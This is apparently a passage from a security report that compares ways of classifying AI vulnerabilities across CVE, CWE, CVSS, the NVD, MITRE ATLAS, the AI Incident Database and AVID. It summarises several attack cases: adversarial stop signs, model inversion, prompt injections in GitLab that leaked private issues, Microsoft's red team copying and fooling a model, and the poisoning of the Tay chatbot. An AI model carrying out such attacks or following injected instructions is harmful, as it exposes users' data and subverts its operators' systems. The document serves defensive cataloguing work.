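Other studies also found that an attack can fool the classifier without changing what the car does. In simulations for *SoK* (2022), altered stop signs fooled the detector at close range, but the driving system had already registered the sign and still decided to stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that none of the representative earlier attacks on stop signs caused system-level effects such as traffic violations. An attack redesigned with the whole system in mind raised the rate of violations by around 70%. The rest of the driving system therefore gives some protection, but an attacker who studies it may get past it.

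*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that signs also blow over in the wind, so designers must make cars that can cope with a missing stop sign. A car that did cope would be at step 1, where Pispa and Halunen put deviations that other controls correct. For the car that failed to show the stop sign, the sign-reading function was in effect unavailable (step 3), although the car as a whole had lost only one of its aids (step 2). If a car drove through a junction because an attacker had chosen to hide the sign there, step 4 or 5 would fit. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the maker of the affected car, but an agreement with the companies kept them from naming the car publicly, so an outsider could not tell which product the level applied to.

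### Model inversion

Pispa and Halunen place model inversion at the deployment stage but don't classify it fully. Suppose someone sends thousands of queries to a diagnostic model that a hospital offers doctors, and works out from the answers that a certain patient had HIV. The affected attribute is privacy.

The level of effect is harder to assign. Every answer was correct, the service never slowed down, and the attacker drew the conclusion on another computer. The case therefore fits the definition of step 1, the lowest on the scale: "little to no effect on the functioning of the AI system". But Pispa and Halunen intend that step mostly for vulnerabilities worth watching in case exploitation becomes easier or more harmful, and the attacker has already exploited this one successfully.

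Step 1 is closer to the text, but another careful cataloguer could argue for step 5. Nobody built the model to reveal patients' records, so the disclosure departs from its creator's intention, and the attacker chooses which patient to investigate. That argument stretches the word "action", though, because the model only did what it does for every doctor.

If the attacker had instead tricked a hospital chatbot into printing the same patient's record, the patient's loss of privacy would be the same. But step 5 would fit easily, because the chatbot would have taken an unintended action at the attacker's direction.

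The privacy label partly solves this problem. Someone who reads "deployment, privacy, step 1" will at least know that the danger is a leak and won't assume the vulnerability is harmless. But the label doesn't show how serious the leak is. It would be the same for an attacker who can guess with 55% accuracy whether a patient was in the training data and for one who can reconstruct whole medical files. A database sorted by level would still list the leaked medical files at the bottom.

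Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) covers such leaks whether or not the model misbehaved. It has a separate category for information that an attacker infers by using a model, and distinguishes between inferring, for example, whether a record was in the training data, what sensitive attributes it had, and what another user typed. Microsoft counts a leak only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result, and rates the leak's severity by how sensitive the data are. The software company Red Hat can likewise rate an AI flaw as critical if attackers could easily use it to read other users' data. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) treats privacy as one of nine kinds of threat and separately records the type of loss to the business, such as confidentiality, legal or reputational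 loss.

A similar addition would fix the three-part classification. For any vulnerability labelled as privacy, the record could state whose information leaks, how sensitive it is and how sure the attacker can be of it. Readers could then take Step 1 as an accurate description of the model's behaviour, without having to treat it as a description of the harm.

### Level is not severity

Pispa and Halunen warn against reading the level as a measure of severity. In their example, an attack that disables a car's collision-avoidance system while the car is moving is at level 3, but one that gives someone some control of the infotainment system is at level 7. A manufacturer that fixed the highest-level flaws first would start with the infotainment system, even though the collision-avoidance failure can be much more severe because people may die in a crash.

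The two measures differ because the level describes what the attacker can make a system do, whereas severity also depends on what the system is for. The infotainment case doesn't quite fit step 7, which describes something close to full control, because the attacker here has only "some". The argument still holds, since even full control of the music would be less dangerous than a crash.

As with poisoning, Microsoft rates a manipulated response as more severe if it affects other users. Its 2023 policy treats the problem as out of scope if only the attacker sees the response. An attacker who gets a model to approve a chosen loan application is at step 5 whether the model is a classroom demonstration or belongs to a bank.

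Pispa and Halunen would like someone to build a scoring system on top of their classification, much as CVSS scores conventional flaws. They expect the variety of settings in which people use AI to make this difficult, but note that a CVE record names the affected product, so an assessor at least knows the setting. Assigning a level is already difficult for the same reason, since the road signs could be anywhere from step 1 to step 5 depending on the car. Even when level is kept separate from severity, the person filling in the record still has to find out how the product uses the model.

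## What software vulnerability records contain: CVE, CWE and CVSS

An outsider who wants to know how a flawed product uses its model would probably start with the product's CVE record, a short, machine-readable file. Its layout follows the *CVE Record Format*, which a CVE Program working group maintains.

### The fields of a CVE record

The numbering authority that assigns the identifier writes the main part of the record. Other approved organisations, such as CISA, can add their own sections. The CVE Program's format requires the authority to give a product, its versions, the type of problem, a prose description and at least one reference. Most other fields, including severity, are optional.

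| Field | Contents | Possible use for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Maker and product name; optionally the package, source repository, component, file or function | Naming a model or data set |
| Versions | Single versions or ranges, each marked affected, unaffected or unknown | Identifying one edition of a model |
| Description | Up to 4,096 characters of prose | Explaining the stage, damage and effect in words |
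| Problem type | A CWE number or free text | Naming the kind of mistake |
| Metrics | CVSS or another scoring system | Rating the damage |
| Impacts | Prose, with an optional number from CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns | Describing what the attacker achieves |
| References | Up to 512 links | Linking to a model card or research article |
| Taxonomy mappings | Links to entries in other classifications | Holding all three proposed labels |

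The format has no field for models or data sets, but several existing fields could identify a model. If the model came from Hugging Face, the authority could enter the site's address as the package collection and the model's name as the package. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*, released in October 2025, added package URLs, which are one-line identifiers that combine a package's source and name. The package URL standard has a type for Hugging Face models. Hugging Face also stores models in Git, a system that gives every saved change a unique code, and a CVE record can use those codes as version numbers. So a record could distinguish a backdoored version of a model from an earlier, clean one.

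An older naming scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), is less suitable. Security scanners use CPE names to match CVE records to a company's installed products. Each name classifies its product as an application, hardware or an operating system, so a model would have to count as an application.

Data sets are harder to record. An authority could list a poisoned data set of photographs as the affected product, which would warn people about to download it. But a company already using a sign classifier needs to know whether the classifier was trained on those photographs, and the format has no field that links a model to its training data. The authority could list the data set as a component of each affected model if it knew which models those were.

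Version 5.2.0 also stopped authorities from adding their own fields to a product entry, so they can't add one for training data there. They can put custom fields elsewhere in their section if the names start with "x_", but other people's software will presumably ignore them.

The taxonomy mappings field is a better place for the proposed labels because it connects a CVE identifier to other classifications, such as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking conventional systems. An authority could name Pispa and Halunen's classification there and attach "deployment", "privacy" and "step 5" without changing the format. People would first have to agree on how to write the labels, including whether the levels start at zero or one.

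### CWE's phases and consequences

The problem type in a record usually points to a CWE entry, which resembles the three-part classification more closely than the record does. Each entry can list the phases in which people may introduce the weakness and the consequences it may have. These consequences can involve accountability, which Pispa and Halunen left out of their attributes.

MITRE lists several phases in which CWE-1427, the weakness behind many prompt injections, can be introduced. Designers can introduce it by giving the model trusted and untrusted instructions without distinguishing between them, and programmers by failing to check what users type. It can also be introduced when a company configures the system or integrates the model into other software. CWE took its phases from ordinary software and hardware engineering, so MITRE puts training that did not account for malicious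 inputs under "implementation", whereas Pispa and Halunen would put it under training.

MITRE says the consequences of CWE-1427 depend entirely on the system around the model. They range from a racial slur in the output to commands run on the application's computers.

These phases describe a type of weakness, so they don't show how a particular flaw arose. If a cataloguer copied all of CWE-1427's phases into the record of a GitLab flaw, the record would imply that somebody had traced the flaw to each phase, when probably only one or two would apply.

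The consequences listed in CWE have the same limitation. GitLab fixed a prompt injection in its "Resolve Vulnerability" feature that let an attacker run commands in a victim's pipeline, the automated series of jobs that builds and tests software. Another prompt injection in GitLab's products exposed private text. Both are possible for this type of weakness, so CWE can't show which one a particular product's users should worry about.

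### CVSS's measures of damage

CVSS describes a single flaw. In version 3.1, an assessor rates how hard the flaw is to exploit and rates the damage to each of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

Some of these ratings overlap with Pispa and Halunen's level of effect. Low damage to availability means reduced performance or interruptions, which is close to step 2, while high damage can mean a complete loss of service, as in step 3. Low damage to integrity can mean that the attacker can change data but can't control the consequences, which resembles undirected action. It can also mean that the attacker has full control over a small amount of data, and the rating alone doesn't show which is the case.

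The assessor also records whether an attack can affect anything beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. Version 4.0 replaces that question with separate damage ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. Pispa and Halunen use a system's "bounds" in a different sense, in which a robot that bends its joints past their normal limits has left its bounds even if the attacker never reaches another computer.

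Neither version measures accuracy or fairness, but version 4.0 has an optional measure for safety. The supplier can mark the risk of injury to people as "present" or "negligible", but this doesn't affect the score. The organisation using the product can also adjust the score for its own circumstances. If it records that a loss of integrity or availability could seriously injure someone, the score can rise. Letting the user organisation make this adjustment suits safety, which depends on how the product is used. But the organisation normally keeps the adjustment to itself, so the public record may never include it.

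### One record: CVE-2024-3303

CVE-2024-3303 describes another GitLab flaw, separate from the one in its AI agents. GitLab (2025), as both the software's maker and the numbering authority, published the record in February 2025. The flaw affects the Enterprise Edition from version 16.0 until the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. According to the description, an attacker could "exfiltrate contents of a private issue using prompt injection", where an issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks.

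GitLab assigned the flaw to CWE-1427 and advised customers to upgrade. The record links to GitLab's issue about the flaw and to a report on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards. GitLab marked both links as requiring permission to view, so most readers could see only the record itself.

The table shows how far that record alone can fill in the three labels.

| Information | Stated | Inferred | Absent |
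|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | The flaw is in released versions, and the attack works over a network | The attacker acts during deployment | The phase in which the flaw arose |
| Affected attributes | High damage to confidentiality and integrity, none to availability | Privacy | Any finding about accuracy, fairness, reliability, resiliency, robustness or safety |
| Level of effect | The attacker can extract the contents of a private issue | Directed action, probably step 5 | What the AI feature had permission to do |
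| AI component | A large language model is involved | The application puts untrusted text into the model's prompt | The model, its version and maker, and the GitLab feature that used it |

The attacker almost certainly acts during deployment. The first affected version, 16.0, suggests roughly when the flaw reached customers, but not whether it began in the design, the code or the model's training. Upgrading GitLab fixes the flaw, so the repair was probably in GitLab's own software, although the new release could instead have switched to a different model.

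The privacy label does not quite fit, because a private issue need not contain personal data or details of the AI system. It could be a plan for next year's products. Most cataloguers would probably still choose privacy, because no other attribute is closer.

The level is the least certain of the three. According to GitLab's CVSS entry, the attack works only if another user does something. Perhaps that user asks an AI feature to summarise a page where the attacker has hidden instructions, and the feature then fetches a private issue the user is allowed to see. Step 5 would fit, because reading issues is part of the feature's normal work. If the user had no right to see the issue, step 7 would fit better.

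### Disagreements about the same flaw

GitLab and the NVD scored this flaw differently. When an attack stays within the vulnerable component, CVSS 3.1 calculates the score like this:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values depend on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another user must take part. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

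GitLab rated both confidentiality and integrity as high, so its impact score was 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.18. The NVD's entry, as republished in CERT.dk's *fkie_cve-2024-3303* (2025), rates integrity as none.

| Assessor | Attack complexity | Damage to integrity | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | High | High | 1.18 | 5.18 | 6.4 |
| NVD | Low | None | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.7 |

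Both scores are medium only because the two disagreements partly cancel out. The NVD rated the attack as easier but less damaging than GitLab did. Combining the NVD's rating for complexity with GitLab's rating for integrity would give 7.3, which is high, while the opposite combination would give 4.8.

The public description supports the NVD's integrity rating, since it mentions only reading an issue. But GitLab knew more about the flaw than it published, and may have had an unpublished reason for its own rating. The NVD's analysts may also have seen more than the public record, because they tagged GitLab's issue as containing an exploit and didn't mark it as requiring permission. GitLab may have opened the issue to the public by then.

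CISA added an assessment using SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method for deciding which flaws to fix first. CISA recorded no known exploitation and rated the technical impact as "total", which in SSVC means that the attacker gains full control of the software's behaviour or access to all the information on the system. This rating is the record's closest match to Pispa and Halunen's level of effect, but it is hard to reconcile with a description of one private issue leaking.

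The NVD also classified the weakness differently. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), which tracks changes to the record, shows CWE-1427 from the day of publication. In August 2025 the NVD added "NVD-CWE-noinfo", the code it uses when it has too little information to choose a type. CERT.dk's copy of the NVD entry contains only that code, so someone searching that data for CWE-1427 would miss the flaw.

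Three organisations disagree this much about conventional measures with published definitions, so they would probably disagree more about fairness or reliability, for which Pispa and Halunen set no thresholds.

### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

CVE exists to name flaws, and GitLab's record does that well. An administrator can check the installed version and upgrade without knowing which language model was involved. Much of the additional classification has come from the NVD, whose analysts "enrich" CVE records after publication. According to the NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, enrichment adds CVSS scores, CWE types, CPE product names and tags for the reference links. These additions don't include any of Pispa and Halunen's three labels.

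Since 15 April 2026, the NVD has prioritized selected records instead of aiming to enrich them all. NIST (2026) attributed the change to a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one.

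*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, lists the three kinds of flaw that now get priority: those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software classed as critical under a 2021 executive order. A flaw in an open model that hobbyists download, or in a hiring tool sold only to private companies, might meet none of these criteria. The NVD would still list the flaw, and anyone can email NIST to ask for it to be enriched, but NIST promises to do so only as resources allow.

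This makes the numbering authority's entry more important for AI products. If GitLab published CVE-2024-3303 today, the NVD would not routinely add a second score, so readers might never learn that anyone disputed the damage to integrity. The loss is smaller for the proposed labels, because the NVD never recorded lifecycle stages or attributes such as fairness. Its analysts also could not name a weakness type for this flaw, although GitLab already had. Better entries from the numbering authorities would help more. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) describe a workshop where more than 250 participants discussed topics including how to link records to the right root cause in CWE.

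The NVD has also started to use more data from other organisations. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), NIST planned to add CISA's SSVC assessments and the authorities' own product data on 17 June, which would affect about 95% of existing records. OpenCVE shows that the NVD modified its entry for CVE-2024-3303 that day, probably as part of the update.

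In August 2026, NIST requested advice on modernising the NVD, with responses due by 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) summarises the questions, most of which concern the use of AI to find, rank and fix flaws in software generally. One is whether identifiers, product names and severity scores remain adequate "in an AI-driven environment", and where there are gaps. People who want records to identify models and training data could propose that in response to this question.

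NIST is revising the CPE naming scheme. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* says the revision should make CPE apply better to hardware and use lessons from more than a decade, but it doesn't mention models or data sets. NIST is also building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help enrich records, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September session on early results from an AI agent workflow at the NVD.

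Such tools could reduce the backlog, but they need facts to work from. The disclose.io post warns that they may confidently generate wrong product names and version ranges. It also notes that attackers can influence the text of CVE descriptions, which could expose a tool that reads them to prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a tool asked in which phase CVE-2024-3303 arose would find only CWE's general list of phases and would have to guess.

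## What MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database contain

A CVE record describes a flaw in a product. ATLAS catalogs what attackers do, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harm. Both cover events that may never get a CVE record, so they are the next places to look for the lifecycle stage, the affected attributes and the level of effect.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies in ATLAS

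MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques". It draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack a system to test it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional systems.

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a method of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has sub-techniques for data sets and for models. Mitigations are defences, and case studies describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques.

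MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics in version 2026.07 of the data file behind its website. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning the model, crafting adversarial examples, or training a stand-in model to practise on.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the size of the ATLAS collection in September 2025. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training site, gives approximate totals for the May 2026 release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives matching totals and adds the number of mitigations.

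| Type of entry | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | About 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | About 69 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

These totals are hard to reconcile with the 31 case studies that Bieringer and colleagues counted for July 2026. They may have used an old figure or left out the exercises, in which researchers rather than criminals attacked the system.

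Part of ATLAS's growth came from a project that MITRE ran with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and expanded coverage of language models and AI agents, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE also switched to monthly releases, so any count goes out of date quickly.

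Each technique has a description, dates, and a list of "platforms", which are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and "enterprise" (a company's ordinary systems). It also has a maturity level, a field that MITRE added in September 2025. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. For instance, MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, but the sub-technique for data sets as only demonstrated.

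Pispa and Halunen's classification has no equivalent of the maturity field, so an attack would get the same three labels whether it had worked once in a laboratory or criminals used it every week.

### The order of an attack

MITRE arranges the tactics as columns in a table, with each tactic's techniques underneath. The columns run from left to right in the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. MITRE's descriptions refer to "the adversary lifecycle", which is different from the lifecycle in Pispa and Halunen's first label.

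One case study describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team on an internal model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, then searched for inputs that the copy got wrong. It used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS puts gaining access to the model, preparing the attack and causing the damage under different tactics. Pispa and Halunen would presumably assign every step to deployment, because the owner had the model in everyday use throughout.

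A single tactic can also span several stages of a system's life. Persistence, for example, means keeping access to a system after its defenders restart a machine or change a password. MITRE notes that attackers often do this by leaving behind poisoned training data or altered models, which they could do before a product's release or years afterwards.

Some techniques have names that suggest a lifecycle stage. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain, or an attacker can insert it after breaking into the system. A reader could reasonably label this technique "training". That label would be wrong for AI Agent Context Poisoning, which MITRE added in 2025, because the attacker tampers with an agent's stored memory or current conversation and doesn't need to touch the model's training.

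MITRE does use the AI system's own lifecycle to label some mitigations. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, shows lifecycle tags on the mitigations for Poison Training Data. These tags mark the stage at which to apply a defence, which may differ from the stage at which the flaw arose or the attacker acts.

Readers have to work out an attack's lifecycle stage from the text. Tidjon and Khomh did this in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), mapping attacks from both ATLAS and AIID to phases of machine learning.

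The tactics are a better guide to damage. Exfiltration means stealing data or models, which harms confidentiality. MITRE's description of the Impact tactic mentions disrupting availability and compromising integrity. A reader can therefore often tell which of the three conventional security properties an attack harms, but no tactic separates a loss of accuracy from a loss of fairness.

The tactics are also a rough guide to the level of effect. Execution means running the attacker's code on a local or remote system, which would usually be step 7 on Pispa and Halunen's scale. Under Impact, MITRE warns that a business process can look fine even though an attacker has altered it for their own benefit, which resembles step 5. But a tactic describes only what the attacker was trying to do, and the outcome is in the text of the case study. In one case, an attack on a facial recognition system used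 by a foreign tax authority caused losses of more than $77 million.

### The fields of a case study

An ATLAS case study has these fields:

- a name, a summary and a date;
- a type, which separates real incidents from exercises;
- the target, meaning the organisation or system under attack;
- the actor, meaning whoever carried out the attack;
- the procedure, a numbered list of steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a few sentences of explanation;
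- references to public sources.

None of these fields identifies the flaw that made the attack possible or the affected versions of the product. The explanation of a step may mention the flaw, but MITRE does not classify it. A company can learn from a case study how an attack works, but cannot easily use it to check whether its own copy of a model is affected.

### Pispa and Halunen's objections to ATLAS

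Pispa and Halunen rejected ATLAS for classifying vulnerabilities because one vulnerability can enable several techniques, some techniques concern the product around the model, and the catalogue is too detailed. They think ATT&CK has the same problems when used to classify conventional vulnerabilities.

In the Microsoft exercise, anyone who could query the model freely could both copy it and test inputs on it. A cataloguer who used techniques as categories would have to enter this one flaw at least twice. A vulnerability record could avoid the duplication by listing every technique that exploits the flaw, and the CVE format already has a field for such links.

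The objection about surrounding products is partly right. Pispa and Halunen say that embedding a model in a product or offering it through an open interface is more an intended use of the system than a vulnerability. ATLAS also includes a technique even further removed from the model, searching research papers and technical blogs to learn how a company uses AI. This involves no flaw, since the company published them on purpose. MITRE lists the platform for this technique as "enterprise", so a reader could use that field to filter it out.

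However, a classification that covered only the model would miss many important flaws. The prompt injections in GitLab's products depended on what the product allowed its AI features to do. Pispa and Halunen include poisoned software libraries, which are also outside the model, in the development phase of their classification.

If each record has one phase, one level of effect and one or more of the seven attributes, Pispa and Halunen's scheme allows 3 × 7 × (2⁷ − 1) = 2,667 classifications, compared with about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. Their complaint about detail therefore can't be about the number of categories alone. Their scheme is easier to use because a cataloguer answers three short questions instead of searching a long list. They wanted readers to see at a glance which parts of an AI system are vulnerable. Grouping the ATLAS techniques by tactic would shorten the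 list to 16, but it would show the attacker's aims and not the vulnerable parts.

MITRE built ATLAS to help organisations assess threats, plan red-team exercises and report attacks. Pispa and Halunen acknowledge that it was not built to classify vulnerabilities. Listing several techniques for one flaw is useful for ATLAS's purposes, because each step of an attack gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. CyberDefenders suggests that a security team go through a case study and ask whether they would see each step happening. In 2023 MITRE was also working with others on the AI Risk Database, a separate tool for finding vulnerabilities in public models.

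### What counts as an incident in AIID

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), and anyone can submit a report. AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of sources on attacks against AI. AIID uses "issue" for harm that has not happened but that somebody expects.

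The AI Incident Database records incidents such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm contributing to a sudden market crash, and a facial recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. But if a researcher finds a serious vulnerability and the maker fixes it before anyone exploits it, there may be no incident to record.

AIID also has "variants", which are events with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Editors group them under the original entry. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, variants, unlike other incidents, do not have to be reported outside AIID first.

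Krawczyk and colleagues cite 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. In July, Bieringer and colleagues counted a little over 1,500 entries. Extra reports don't necessarily add technical information, because many news articles retell the same story.

Nearly every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, a title, a short description, an approximate date, the organisation that allegedly deployed the system, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and the system involved. None of these fields records a lifecycle stage, an affected attribute or a level of effect. Readers have to look for these in several optional classifications that other groups designed.

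### The optional classifications

The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses two taxonomies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which it calls CSETv0 and CSETv1. It also uses the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Classification | Main contents | Closest part of Pispa and Halunen's scheme |
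|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Type of failure, degree of autonomy, hardware, data inputs, expertise of the users | Affected attributes |
| CSETv1 | Whether and what kind of harm occurred | Safety and fairness |
| GMF | The system's goal, its AI methods, and the technical cause of the failure | Lifecycle stage, indirectly |
| MIT | Type of risk, the entity that caused it, intent and timing | Lifecycle stage; affected attributes |

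CSETv0 sorts failures into specification, robustness and assurance. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator really wanted. Pispa and Halunen measure level of effect against a similar baseline. In a robustness failure, the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs. Pispa and Halunen use "robustness" more narrowly, for attacks, so copying the label across would be misleading. In an assurance failure, people couldn't adequately monitor or control the system.

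CSET's later work defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that suffered, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. These criteria separate harm that an AI system caused from harm that happened near one. But they start from the victim, and the same harm can come from very different flaws. A wrongful arrest could result from poisoned training data, too few training photographs of some groups, or a police officer who ignored the system's low confidence in the match.

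GMF comes closest to recording the cause of a failure. An annotator might record that a system's goal was to identify people, that it used a particular kind of neural network, and that it failed because of insufficient training data. A reader could then infer that the flaw arose in training. Because incident reports can be short and incomplete, GMF lets annotators state how confident they are and attach the passage that supports their choice. CVE records would benefit from similar annotations. GitLab and the NVD, for example, rated CVE-2024-3303 differently, and neither published the evidence for its rating.

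MIT's is the only one of the four with an explicit lifecycle variable. This variable, timing, records the stage "at which the risk is presented as occurring", mainly as before or after deployment. For incidents, it mostly records when the harm occurred, so a backdoor introduced in training, an altered road sign and a false entry in a document store would probably all count as "post-deployment".

The MIT classification also sorts risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Two of the domains, "discrimination and toxicity" and "privacy and security", overlap with fairness and privacy in Pispa and Halunen's list. But the domains are subjects of concern, so a risk's domain doesn't show which property of the system got worse. For example, problems with accuracy and reliability would presumably both go under MIT's domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

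All these classifications are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors had filled them in unevenly. Most entries have only the core fields. A search of AIID for failures caused by insufficient training data would find only the incidents that an annotator had classified that way, so the number of results could not be treated as a count of all such failures.

### Tay in both catalogues

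Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It soon began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft removed it within 24 hours. ATLAS and AIID both have an entry on the incident.

ATLAS classifies the event as a poisoning attack by users of the online forum 4chan. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study has four steps, under the tactics AI Model Access, Initial Access, Persistence and Impact. The attackers reached Tay through its public account. Because Tay learned from its conversations, they worked together to repeatedly send it offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command. Tay eventually used such language unprompted with people who had taken no part in the attack. PromptRiskDB links no CVE identifiers to the case.

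MITRE classifies the Initial Access step of the Tay attack under "Data", a technique in its supply-chain compromise group. This makes sense if the people talking to Tay count as suppliers of its training data. But Pispa and Halunen list supply-chain vulnerabilities under development and the poisoning of training data under training. The attack itself took place during deployment. A program that translated ATLAS techniques into lifecycle stages could therefore give Tay all three labels.

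AIID's entry on Tay is Incident 6, with 28 reports. Its short description doesn't mention an attack. The core fields list Microsoft as a developer and deployer, Twitter users as the victims, and Tay as one of its own developers, which is presumably a data entry error.

The Tay entry has labels from CSETv0, CSETv1 and MIT. AIID also lists GMF, the classification most likely to have described the technical cause, as applied, but shows no values for it. CSETv0's annotators marked Tay as a failure of specification, robustness and assurance, which are all three available options. They rated its autonomy as medium, meaning a human oversees the system's actions. That seems doubtful, because Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted by Fortune (2016), suggested that Microsoft could have moderated Tay manually for the first few days, which implies that nobody was checking its messages before they appeared.

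A program assigned the incident's MIT labels, which list the timing as post-deployment, the main cause as the AI, and the outcome as unintentional. The last label is correct from Microsoft's point of view, but the attackers intended to make the chatbot racist. A researcher who searched AIID for intentional harm would therefore miss a case that ATLAS classifies as a coordinated attack.

| | ATLAS | AIID | What a reader must supply |
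|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | No field; the steps describe poisoning through conversations after release | Post-deployment | When the flaw arose, and whether learning after release counts as training or deployment |
| Affected attributes | No field; the text describes offensive replies to innocent users | Failures of specification, robustness and assurance; exposure to toxic content | A translation into the seven attributes |
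| Level of effect | No level; the last step is under Impact | No level; autonomy is rated medium | How far the attackers chose what Tay wrote, and what Tay's normal bounds were |

A reader filling in the missing attributes would probably start with safety, which Pispa and Halunen define to include harm to society. Reliability would also fit if Tay's replies changed unpredictably. There is some evidence that resiliency was affected too. One article in AIID reports that Tay returned briefly, posted about smoking drugs, and went offline again, so Microsoft had not restored normal service. Fairness is less clear, because Tay insulted groups of people but made no decisions about them, and the usual measures of fairness compare decisions.

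The level of effect depends on which messages we consider. Attackers who used the "repeat after me" command chose Tay's exact words, and posting messages was Tay's normal function, so this was directed action within its bounds (step 5). When Tay later insulted strangers unprompted, the attackers had influenced its language but had not chosen the message or the victim, which is closer to step 4. Tay was unavailable by the next day (step 3), but only because Microsoft had switched it off.

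The stage is harder to determine because it is unclear what the flaw was. MITRE blames the way Tay learned from its users. In 2016, Fortune at least partly blamed Tay's habit of repeating what people told it and an apparent lack of filters for specific terms such as racist labels. A chatbot can repeat a racist message even if its training data was not poisoned. If Tay was only repeating its users, the flaw would be in its design, and the stage would be development.

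Microsoft disputed part of this account. In a statement archived in the AI Incident Database, the company wrote that it had built in "a lot of filtering" and tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Both accounts could be true if the filters missed the terms the attackers used. Measuring how much of the damage came from repetition and how much from learning would require comparing Tay's messages with what its users had just typed, then checking whether Tay still produced similar language after Microsoft removed the attackers' conversations from its data.

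## AVID, a database organised by effect and lifecycle stage

AVID also has an entry on Tay. AVID's *Schema*, a page of its documentation, lists the entry's labels as "Ingest Poisoning", "Group Fairness", "Toxicity" and, for the lifecycle stage, "Deployment". AVID therefore has counterparts to two of Pispa and Halunen's three labels, but not to the third, the level of effect. This overlap makes it the closest thing to a practical trial of their idea.

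According to AVID's *Introduction*, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance wanted to connect the software flaws in the NVD, the attacks in ATLAS and the incidents in AIID. Unlike ATLAS, which is about deliberate attacks, AVID was also meant to cover unintended failures.

### The effect view and the lifecycle view

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways of classifying a record, by effect and by lifecycle stage. The effect view is for auditors who assess the risks of a data set, a model or a whole system. It has three domains, each divided into categories and subcategories. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the full list.

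| Domain | Categories | Some subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Software vulnerability; supply chain compromise; over-permissive API; model bypass; exfiltration; data poisoning | Adversarial example; model inversion; model theft; insufficient training data |
| Ethics | Bias and discrimination; explainability; user actions; misinformation | Group fairness; individual fairness; toxicity |
| Performance | Data issues; model issues; privacy; safety | Data drift; feedback loops; accuracy; physical safety |

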